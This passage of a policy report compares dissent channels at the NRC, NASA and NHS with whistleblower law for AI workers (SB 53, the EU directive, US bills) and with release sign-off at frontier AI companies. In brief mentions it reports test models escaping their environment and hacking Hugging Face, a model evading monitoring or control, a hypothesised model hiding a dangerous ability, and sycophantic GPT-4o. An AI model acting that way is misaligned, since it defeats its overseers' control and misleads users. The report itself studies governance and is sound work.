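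The next survey, by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020), had a response rate of 76 per cent. Fewer than half the answers about the two procedures were favourable, and non-supervisory staff were much more negative than managers. The questions also covered whether people knew about the procedures and thought they worked, so the answers do not reflect fear alone. Opinions of the agency had also worsened on nearly every other subject, so a wider loss of confidence in management may have contributed to the result.

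### NASA's technical authorities and Starliner

After *Columbia*, NASA separated responsibility for a mission's schedule and budget from responsibility for its technical safety. Programme managers run the mission. Technical authorities, who are senior specialists in engineering, safety and crew health, have their own reporting line and funding that the programme does not control. Programme managers need their agreement before accepting a significant safety risk.

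NASA also has a dissent procedure that lets anyone on a project team appeal a decision to the next level of management, and then on up to the head of the agency. When time allows, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. In an emergency, they can present their case orally. The manager above them decides and records the decision for the dissenter. The procedure has no fixed deadline. Because these appeals follow the chain of command, the system's independence comes from its separate line of technical authorities.

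Harrison compared the NRC with other organisations and noted that NASA lets people submit differing views anonymously and has an ombudsman, an official who helps to resolve disputes informally. NASA's only measures of how well its dissent process worked were questions in its safety culture surveys, so the evidence comes mostly from individual missions.

The most recent difficult case was the first crewed flight of Starliner, Boeing's capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. It launched in June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, for a planned stay of about a week. Helium leaked, and several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. NASA and Boeing argued for much of the summer about whether the astronauts could safely return in it. In August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, and the two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule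 the following March.

In February 2026 NASA released its investigators' report on the Starliner incident. The investigators found "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" as well as hardware failures, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*, and called the leadership "overly risk-tolerant" (Michigan Public, 2026). Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* mentions safety engineers "being berated on muted mics" and a climate in which people ignored dissenting views. Jared Isaacman, NASA's head, wrote that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" (The Space Review), meaning that people had pushed too hard for the programme's success.

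The same pressure affected how NASA classified the event. Damage of more than $2 million qualifies as a "type A mishap", the most serious category, and Starliner's costs were more than 100 times that threshold. But at first NASA did not declare any mishap, which Isaacman attributed to concern for the programme's reputation. Boeing, in a statement quoted by KQ2, said it had since "driven significant cultural changes".

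The Starliner mission ended better than *Columbia*'s. The investigators credited it with preserving the crew's safety, and the people who doubted the capsule got the cautious return they wanted. It is unclear how much the dissent procedure contributed, since the thruster failures were obvious to everyone and SpaceX offered another way home, advantages that *Columbia*'s engineers did not have.

Starliner does count against the idea that an independent reporting line makes dissent safe. A separate budget stops a programme manager from cutting a safety engineer's post, but it does not stop colleagues from abusing the engineer on a muted line, and such abuse leaves no decision to appeal. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, sees many of the same problems as in the 2003 *Columbia* accident. He and Amy Edmondson studied that accident and found that the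 culture and team dynamics had made it hard for experts to voice dissent.

### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

England's health service gave staff a person to talk to rather than a formal technical procedure. In 2015 Sir Robert Francis, a senior barrister, reported that staff who wanted to raise concerns could not always rely on the NHS to back them, and that this had harmed both patients and staff. The government accepted his recommendation to create Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, with a National Guardian's Office to lead and train them. There were more than 1,500 guardians by May 2026, according to the Office's *Every Voice Counts* (2026).

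Anyone who works in an organisation with a guardian can go to the guardian with an idea for improvement or about anything that gets in the way of good care, including a danger to patients or a colleague's behaviour. The guardian listens, keeps the person's name confidential where possible, takes the matter to someone who can act on it and reports back. The guardian cannot decide the matter, and no national rule sets a deadline for resolving it. Most guardians work for the organisation whose managers they have to challenge.

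NHS staff use guardians far more than NRC staff use their procedures. Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in 2017/18 and about 32,000 in 2023/24. The later figure is about 21 cases per 1,000 workers, based on an NHS workforce of roughly 1.5 million. In 2015 the NRC's 3,670 employees filed 14 formal objections, or about 4 per 1,000. This fivefold difference does not measure relative effectiveness, because a conversation about a rude colleague takes much less effort than a written case against a reactor licence, and the national guardian figures don't show how many decisions were corrected.

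In 2023/24, about 4 per cent of cases involved someone who reported detriment for speaking up. This is far lower than the NRC's 75 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. A guardian records detriment that a person reports in connection with a case. If a nurse's manager drops her from a training course six months after the case closes, the figures will include it only if she goes back and tells the guardian.

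The NHS Staff Survey includes people who never went to a guardian. In 2020 about 66 per cent of staff felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them. The figure fell to about 62 per cent and stayed there from 2021 to 2024, while the number of guardian cases rose by more than half. Staff may have become more willing to use guardians without feeling any safer with their managers. The pandemic and staff shortages could also have lowered the survey results, which might have fallen further without guardians.

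The national office no longer exists. In July 2025, Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of patient safety recommended closing it, and NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) set the closure for the end of June 2026. NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, took over support for guardians and their online training, while hospitals and other providers took on more responsibility for the arrangements. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects providers, has oversight. The guardian role remains in the standard NHS contract for 2026/27, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS* (2025).

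Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that experts told the *Health Service Journal* the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. A nurse may well hesitate to complain about a hospital through a system that the hospital and its national managers now run. But the experts' forecast dates from April 2026, and the new arrangements are too recent for anyone to have tested it.

The guardians need support too. Patient Safety Learning's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) describes a survey that found a gap between the support guardians are supposed to get and what they get. Since July, providers have had to make sure that guardians can get psychological help. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that a national assistance programme for guardians ends on 31 December 2026. A guardian who depends on an employer for pay, hours and emotional support has some of the same reasons for caution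 as the staff who come for help.

### Independence, replies and support from the top

The three systems differ in how independent they are of management, what answer they owe the objector, and what evidence they produce about results.

| | NRC procedures | NASA | NHS guardians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Senior managers decide; the panel only advises | Technical authorities have their own budget and reporting line | Guardian usually works for the provider; a separate national office existed until June 2026 |
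| Duty to reply | Written reasons, with a goal in business days | Recorded decision, no fixed deadline | Guardian reports back, no fixed deadline |
| Evidence on use | Yearly counts | Survey questions | Yearly counts |
| Evidence on users' treatment | Two small, conflicting surveys | Accounts from individual missions | Reported detriment in about 4% of cases |

Independence explains the differences least well. NASA's technical authorities are the most independent, but Starliner's safety engineers still met hostility. Independence may nevertheless be necessary, because without it someone with a stake in the decision can politely dismiss an objection, which rarely leads to a public investigation.

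The best evidence for a duty to reply comes from the NRC, where differing professional opinions and non-concurrences were filed under the same leaders and the same ban on reprisal. A differing professional opinion brought a panel, written reasons and an appeal, and seven of the nine people surveyed said the agency had fully considered their views. Non-concurrences stay with the managers approving the document, and 32 per cent of the people who filed them said the same. However, non-concurrences also came at a more awkward time, as colleagues were trying to finish a document, and only people who had stayed at the agency answered the survey on differing professional opinions. A proper reply probably makes objectors feel heard, but this comparison cannot establish that it protects their careers.

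Support from leaders looks like the strongest explanation for whether people feel safe dissenting. Isaacman blamed leadership for Starliner, and attitudes to management were among the best predictors of how NRC staff rated the agency's safety culture in 2020. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence that leaders did not support dissent is that dissenters were treated badly. A fair test would need a separate measure of what leaders did, such as how often they reversed a decision or disciplined a manager who retaliated.

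Comparing the NRC, NASA and the NHS cannot separate these causes, because the three also differ in size, in the kind of work they do and in what they count as an objection. Changes within one organisation are more informative. Two happened in 2026, one at the NRC and one at the NHS, but neither makes a good experiment. The NRC handles so few cases that if the share of objections that changed a decision fell from 40 to 20 per cent, there would be two successes in a typical year instead of four, which could easily be chance. The NHS has plenty of cases, but its national office closed for everyone at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

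### When the channel itself does harm

Critics of dissent channels argue that using one marks a person as a troublemaker. In a 1994 survey, some NRC staff described filing as "suicidal to your career" and expected colleagues to see a filer as a "non-team player". In 2018, NRC refused Lochbaum's appeal for the blacked-out results, explaining that very few people had used the procedures and that the public already knew many of their names.

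When few people use a dissent channel, those who do are more easily labelled as complainers. Suppose 50 of an organisation's 1,000 employees are habitual complainers and half of them use the channel. If only 2 per cent of the other 950 use it, 25 of the 44 users are complainers, and a colleague who assumes that a user is a complainer will be right 57 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of the others use it, complainers are 25 of the 215 users, or about 12 per cent. The label also reinforces itself, because reasonable people avoid the channel to escape it, which raises the proportion of complainers among the remaining users.

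A channel that handles minor matters as well as serious ones therefore protects its users better, which is an advantage of the guardians' broad remit. Confidentiality also helps, though less in a small team. Awards are less certain to help. Six of the nine NRC objectors had one, and colleagues can learn from an award that management values dissent, but they also learn who dissented.

Managers may also stop listening once a channel exists. A manager who does not want to deal with a concern can tell the employee to file it, then treat it as someone else's responsibility. The flat NHS survey results alongside rising case numbers are consistent with this worry, but they are also consistent with guardians helping people whose managers had never listened. The number of cases cannot show which explanation is right because, as Harrison observes, filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. No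 one can count the disagreements that colleagues resolve in ordinary conversation, either.

The NRC tries to prevent this by expecting staff to talk to their supervisor before they file. For an employee who fears her supervisor, that means going first to the person the channel should let her bypass. It would be safer to make the conversation optional and have the manager account for it afterwards. Whoever receives the objection could ask whether the employee had raised it before, with whom, and what that manager did about it. If the same manager's name kept coming up, senior managers would know that this manager had stopped listening to staff.

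## What the law protects

An employer that creates a dissent channel can also close it. Whistleblower law gives staff rights that their employer cannot withdraw, but it protects disclosures of certain problems, not disagreement in general. An employee usually has to show that the law covers her, the person she told and the kind of problem she described.

### Lawful dangers

Reporting a problem to a manager can count as whistleblowing under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which applies to employees in every industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employee may tell a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a violation of the law.

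That last condition excludes many challenges to automated decisions. A caseworker who reports a mistake by writing "this score is wrong", or a tester who warns of a danger by writing "this model isn't ready", has not alleged that anyone broke the law, so section 1102.5 probably would not stop an employer from marking them down. The condition gives courts something definite to check, since a judge has no obvious test for whether a launch was unwise. But it leaves large gaps in protection when an industry is new and few laws apply to it, which was one complaint in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter from AI company employees.

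*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the rest of American law as patchy. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law, but it protects only government employees. Federal law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations. A federal caseworker who warns of a lawful danger can therefore have more protection than a researcher at a private AI company who does the same.

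In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body beforehand. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident did not trigger California's disclosure rules. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, and in August asked the state to extend its AI law to models still in training or evaluation.

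### Who can report what under SB 53

That law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets some employees report a danger even when no rule has been broken.

Every employee of a company covered by SB 53 can report a violation of SB 53 itself. For large developers, this includes breaches of their own safety commitments, because they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and its commitments are legally binding, as the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) explains. If a developer's framework commits it to certain tests before a release and managers skip them, the release is unlawful rather than just unwise, and any employee can report it. But a company can narrow this right by making vaguer promises.

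When a company has complied with its framework and the law, only a "covered employee" can report a danger. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines the term as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

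The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety. Depending on the reading, it could include anyone in information security, since they help prevent theft of the weights, or only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide, so an engineer may not learn whether the law protected her until after she has spoken up.

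The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
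- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold concerns the size of the possible harm more than its likelihood. Suppose one model has a 1 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people in a single incident, and another is almost certain to kill 40. The first risk could qualify if a court accepts 1 per cent as "material", but the second cannot, even though it would kill four times as many people on average. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not qualify, and a cyberattack that a person directed would not. This part of the law would almost certainly not have protected the testers who thought the sycophantic version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, because flattering users isn't on the list.

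### The anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the company to update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. The company must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person does not receive it under this rule.

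A manager therefore cannot lawfully keep such a report from the board, so the channel gives objectors a second route. But it sets no deadline for a decision and cannot pause one. A company could release a model the day after an objection, send the objector an accurate update a month later and tell the board two months after that. Courts can issue injunctions under the same section, but these are for violations such as retaliation. An injunction might get an objector her job back without delaying the model's release.

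The word "reasonable" also leaves companies considerable freedom. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company's own lawyers could run the channel, although their duty is to the company. The law does not explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify who sent a report, which is easier to do when only a few people can use the channel.

An employee can use the channel legitimately and still lack protection from retaliation. To use it, she needs only a sincere, good-faith belief that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The ban on retaliation applies if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it, which depends on whether her evidence would justify the belief.

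Suppose a covered researcher sees a model give suspiciously safe answers in three tests and sincerely believes the model is hiding a dangerous ability. She reports this anonymously, but her manager recognises her writing and moves her to a worse job. If a court decides that the three test results did not give her reasonable cause for her belief, she has no claim under this part of SB 53, even though she used the reporting channel as intended.

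An employee does not have to be right to be protected, but she must have had enough evidence for her belief at the time. Early warnings usually rest on the least evidence, so this requirement exposes people to retaliation for reporting a problem when it may still be easy to fix. California could close this gap by banning retaliation for every good-faith report made through the internal channel, while keeping the higher standard for reports to outsiders.

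### The burden of proof and the $10,000 penalty

If an employee sues for retaliation, the burden of proof shifts partway through the case. She must first prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her protected report was a contributing factor in what happened to her. The report need not have been the only reason or the main one.

The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons" if she had never made the report. This standard of proof is higher than the one she had to meet. A company that downgrades a researcher three weeks after her report would need something like a critical appraisal from before the report, or evidence that it gave the same rating to colleagues who did similar work and reported nothing.

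The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every eleven minutes.

A private lawsuit could cost the company more, though lawyers disagree about how much. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, which advises employers, writes in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* that covered employees can pursue damages. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the new section does not spell out damages or back pay, and expects litigation over what employees can recover. The section does provide for lawyers' fees if the employee wins. It also requires courts to consider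 the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction. Any such injunction stays in force while the employer appeals.

### Which companies SB 53 covers

The ban on retaliation applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must provide an anonymous channel. The National Law Review notes that affiliates' revenue counts towards this total.

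In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI identified only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. That list is now out of date, as METR's summary, updated on 28 July 2026, describes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and others as governed by SB 53 and similar laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including Meta and Microsoft. But it also states that no current model reaches the computing threshold, which would mean that the law covers no companies and conflicts with the Institute's findings.

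California may still change which companies the law covers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026) includes this among the choices the state faces as it implements the law. The number of covered companies will probably grow, since one projection reported by JD Supra puts about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For now, an employee at a smaller company may not know whether its largest training run is big enough for SB 53 to cover her.

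Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, whose whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it also requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries. METR points to a broader provision that bars retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation of the act and does not limit whom an employee may tell, so it may protect someone who goes to the press. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions, but employees there can use the state's general whistleblower law.

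### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in a long list of areas. eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* gives public procurement, financial services and product safety as examples. The directive does not protect someone who reports a dangerous decision that breaches none of the listed laws.

Article 87 of the AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of that act. The protection began on 2 August 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) had announced. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, had opened its reporting tool on 24 November 2025. For about eight months in between, people who reported breaches of the AI Act had to rely mainly on anonymity. The law protected only some reports, such as those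 that also concerned data privacy or consumer protection, according to BABL AI's *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected AI Act Violations*.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where a person who files a report can follow the case and answer questions while remaining anonymous. The person can use the tool in any official EU language and attach documents.

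Contractors have a much stronger position in the EU than in California. The AI Office's tool is open to contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), and the directive protects people who work for contractors and suppliers. SB 53 and California's general law protect only employees. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but she would have to do so before the court considered the retaliation. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so California's laws leave out some of the people most likely to find it.

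The directive also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, but SB 53 does not. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a serious omission in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. A researcher there might be willing to risk her own career but not her husband's.

Under Article 21 of the directive, once someone shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, a court presumes that the harm was retaliation. Whoever caused the harm must then prove that they acted on "duly justified grounds", according to JD Supra's *EU Whistleblower Directive*. In California, the employee has to connect the report to the harm before the burden of proof shifts. The directive also protects people from liability for breaking confidentiality if they had reasonable grounds to believe they needed to do so to reveal the breach.

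The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to protecting internal challenge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter, which commits them to promoting a healthy risk culture. METR lists allowing staff to challenge risk decisions as one way of doing so, and those decisions could include the lawful release of a model. But the companies made this promise to regulators, so a researcher in San Francisco cannot easily enforce it herself.

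### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, it would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health and safety, without SB 53's threshold of 50 people. It would cover independent contractors and former employees. Luskin adds that it would void agreements that force workers into private arbitration, which SB 53 permits.

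In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues compared them in August 2026. If both houses have not passed Grassley's bill by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027, he will have to introduce it again.

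Federal legislation could also remove protection. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Such a law could suspend parts of SB 53, depending on its final wording. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee set out a rival framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

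### The caseworker and the safety researcher

The invented caseworker overrode a fraud score and later received a poor appraisal for slow work. Suppose a safety researcher at a large AI company tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. She tells the head of research that a new model needs two more weeks of testing. The company releases it anyway, and she is described as "obstructive" in her next appraisal.

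| Law | Caseworker | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Covered if she had reasonable cause to believe that she was reporting a violation; the override alone is unlikely to count | Covered on the same terms, for example if the release broke the company's own framework |
| SB 53's provision on catastrophic risk | Not covered, since her employer does not develop frontier models | Probably a covered employee; must show reasonable cause to believe that the release posed a catastrophic danger |
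| EU directive | Covered if she reported a breach of a listed EU law, such as data protection law | Covered if EU law governs her contract and she reported a breach of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Doubtful, since the bill is written for AI workers | Covered if she reasonably believed that there was a substantial and specific danger |

The caseworker typed in the override box that a letter explains the claimant's moves. That reason concerns the facts of one case. To gain protection in California, she would have to tell her managers something more, such as that the office is withholding money claimants are legally entitled to. In the EU, she could report that staff have no real power to release payments, so the office is making decisions by software alone, in breach of the GDPR. If the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to her office, she could also report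 that it has not given the people who oversee the system the authority they need.

The AI Office may not be the right recipient, because the tool's page describes it as for people connected to AI providers, and her office only uses the software. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* also mentions deployers. She would be safer checking with a national authority first.

Even if she reported a violation, the appraisal would be hard to challenge, because she was probably slower than her colleagues. An employer with records of everyone's speed could argue that it would have given her the same mark without the report. The law protects her report, but not necessarily the careful work that led to it. An employer that wants this work done would have to set targets that allow time for it.

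The researcher has better evidence of a connection, since "obstructive" seems to refer to her objection. Her problem is showing that she had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. If a test had shown the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, she could point to the result. But she objected because tests were missing, so she has little evidence of what they would have found. The *Columbia* engineers were in much the same position.

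Her best argument may therefore rest on the company's framework. If the framework promised the missing tests, she can report a broken promise without proving any danger. If it promised only "appropriate testing", her case is much weaker. Ganz and Koch suggest in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that American insiders might report to the AI Office, and she could do so from San Francisco. But the directive would be unlikely to protect her job there, and SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators.

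### How broad protection should be

Supporters of wider protection argue that current laws leave out people who are well placed to see a problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed SB 53's protections, and an official analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), records the removal of contractors. Ganz and Koch add that legislators cut protection for outside organisations that evaluate models. A company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from warning the company's board or a regulator. Koch has a professional interest in the question because he founded AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, but the gap is clear from the statute's definition of a covered employee.

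Employers reasonably worry that a report about a model may reveal trade secrets, such as how the company trained it, or show how someone could misuse it. This is a good reason to restrict who may receive a report but a weak reason to restrict who may make one, because a contractor who tells the attorney general about a danger discloses no more than an employee would. SB 53 already requires the attorney general to leave trade secrets out of published reports. The risk is greater in Illinois if its broader provision protects disclosures to the press.

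A lower threshold would also bring in more weak claims. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that SB 53 should produce better-informed reports by covering only a narrow group of employees, who are best placed to assess the risks. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades without courts requiring a catastrophe. It still excludes vague unease, and seems a better filter than the number of possible deaths.

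But the agencies that receive reports must be able to assess them. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a leading AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, though the respondents were probably not typical of all staff. If officials cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one, protecting more reports will mostly add to the number waiting for review. California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert.

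The other worry is that someone who expects a bad appraisal will report a danger first, to make herself harder to dismiss. Suppose 100 people get poor appraisals after making reports, 30 in retaliation and 70 for bad work. If employees must prove the employer's motive and one victim in five can do so, 6 of the 30 victims win. If employers must instead prove an honest reason, and fail to do so for 27 victims and 14 poor performers, 41 people win, about a third of whom did bad work.

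SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring the employee to show first that her report contributed to the appraisal. It also lets companies discipline staff for unrelated conduct, even while a temporary injunction is in force. Greenberg Traurig advises employers to review every adverse action against covered employees to confirm that it is not retaliatory. Employers can also record problems with an employee's work when they occur, so that the evidence exists if she later makes a report.

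## Internal challenge at frontier AI companies

California's SB 53 gives some employees an anonymous channel for warnings about catastrophic risk, but it lets each company decide who approves a model and who hears other objections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which sets out how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and what it must do before releasing them. The frameworks differ greatly in how much they disclose about who makes these decisions.

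### Sign-off at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group first reviews the test results and safeguards. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards, but it cannot block a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group.

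Therefore, nobody below the chief executive can halt a release unless the chief executive has delegated the decision. The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, and OpenAI (2025) says the board's Safety and Security Committee has authority to delay a release. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval.

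A board's formal powers can be hard to use, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023. They removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were then replaced, as two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, noted in a 2024 letter to Altman. Delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, but a director considering it may still worry about being replaced.

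OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff who are worried about a model to talk first to the people working on it. If that fails, or they feel uncomfortable doing so, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that has run since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance also manages the hotline, so both options lead to the same team. Staff reporting misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, have more choice and can go to a manager, human resources, the legal department or security investigators.

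Compliance consults experts and may pass a safety concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. The policy does not let the objector take the concern to the board without Compliance. The team probably has less of a stake in a launch than a product manager does, but its task is to check whether the right people are deciding with enough information. Compliance may therefore not pass on an objection from an employee who thinks the right people had all the facts and still chose badly.

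The policy also sets deadlines for misconduct reports that it does not set for safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some kinds of case, it may contact the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation. It promises people who raise a safety concern anonymously only that Compliance will tell them when the review is over. (SB 53's monthly updates may apply to some of them.)

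The policy is generous in other ways. It covers contractors and counts deliberately isolating someone as retaliation. Employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, which makes it easier to object with evidence. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated it the most comprehensive policy among frontier AI companies. But honest feedback and performance management do not count as retaliation, so a researcher who claimed that a poor appraisal was retaliation would have to show that the feedback was not honest.

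Some of these arrangements may soon change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, still refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for who approves a release. In August, Constantin reported that the company was revising that framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A day earlier, Constantin had covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains.

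### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for training and release. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions. Read literally, this lets the officer stop a release by withholding approval. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two, and it does not protect the officer from being replaced after refusing approval.

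Anthropic publishes its risk assessments every three to six months, not with every new model. Staff criticise a draft, and their comments go to the chief executive and the officer. After the two have decided, they send the comments and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. A criticism can therefore reach directors without a manager's permission, though usually too late to affect the decision. The board and the trust must approve a report beforehand only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies already create.

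Staff who think Anthropic has broken its own policy can report this anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients, the officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, including unsubstantiated ones, so no single person can keep a report from the directors.

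This route covers only breaches of the policy, and a rewrite in February 2026 left fewer commitments that could be breached. Anthropic now describes its safety roadmap as "public goals" instead of "hard commitments", and says it cannot commit on its own to the precautions it recommends for the whole industry. A release may therefore comply with the policy even if a researcher thinks it is dangerous. At about the same time, Anthropic (2026) improved its reporting policy by adding channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help employees who are unsure and do not want to accuse anyone.

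Google DeepMind has published the least. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a person or committee. The governance section is one paragraph long and mentions "escalation procedures" but does not describe them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls this section thin.

Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and a separate council on artificial general intelligence that includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The forum can presumably refuse a release, but it is unclear who belongs to it, whether its members can outvote the chief executive, or whether a worried researcher can put an item on either body's agenda.

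| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Where objections go | Colleagues first, then Compliance | At least two recipients, for breaches of the policy | Unspecified "escalation procedures" |
| Route to the board | Through Compliance, at its discretion | Quarterly updates on all reports of breaches | Directors sit on a council; no staff route described |
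| Can anyone below the chief executive halt a release? | Only a designee | Possibly the officer | Possibly the forum |

Objecting to a model's training is generally harder than objecting to its release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release when a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability, but requires them during development only at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI began rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind likewise requires its main safeguards against misuse before outside release, not before further development. Under both frameworks, a researcher who wants to stop a training run usually can't cite a rule that the company has broken.

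### The testers' unease about GPT-4o

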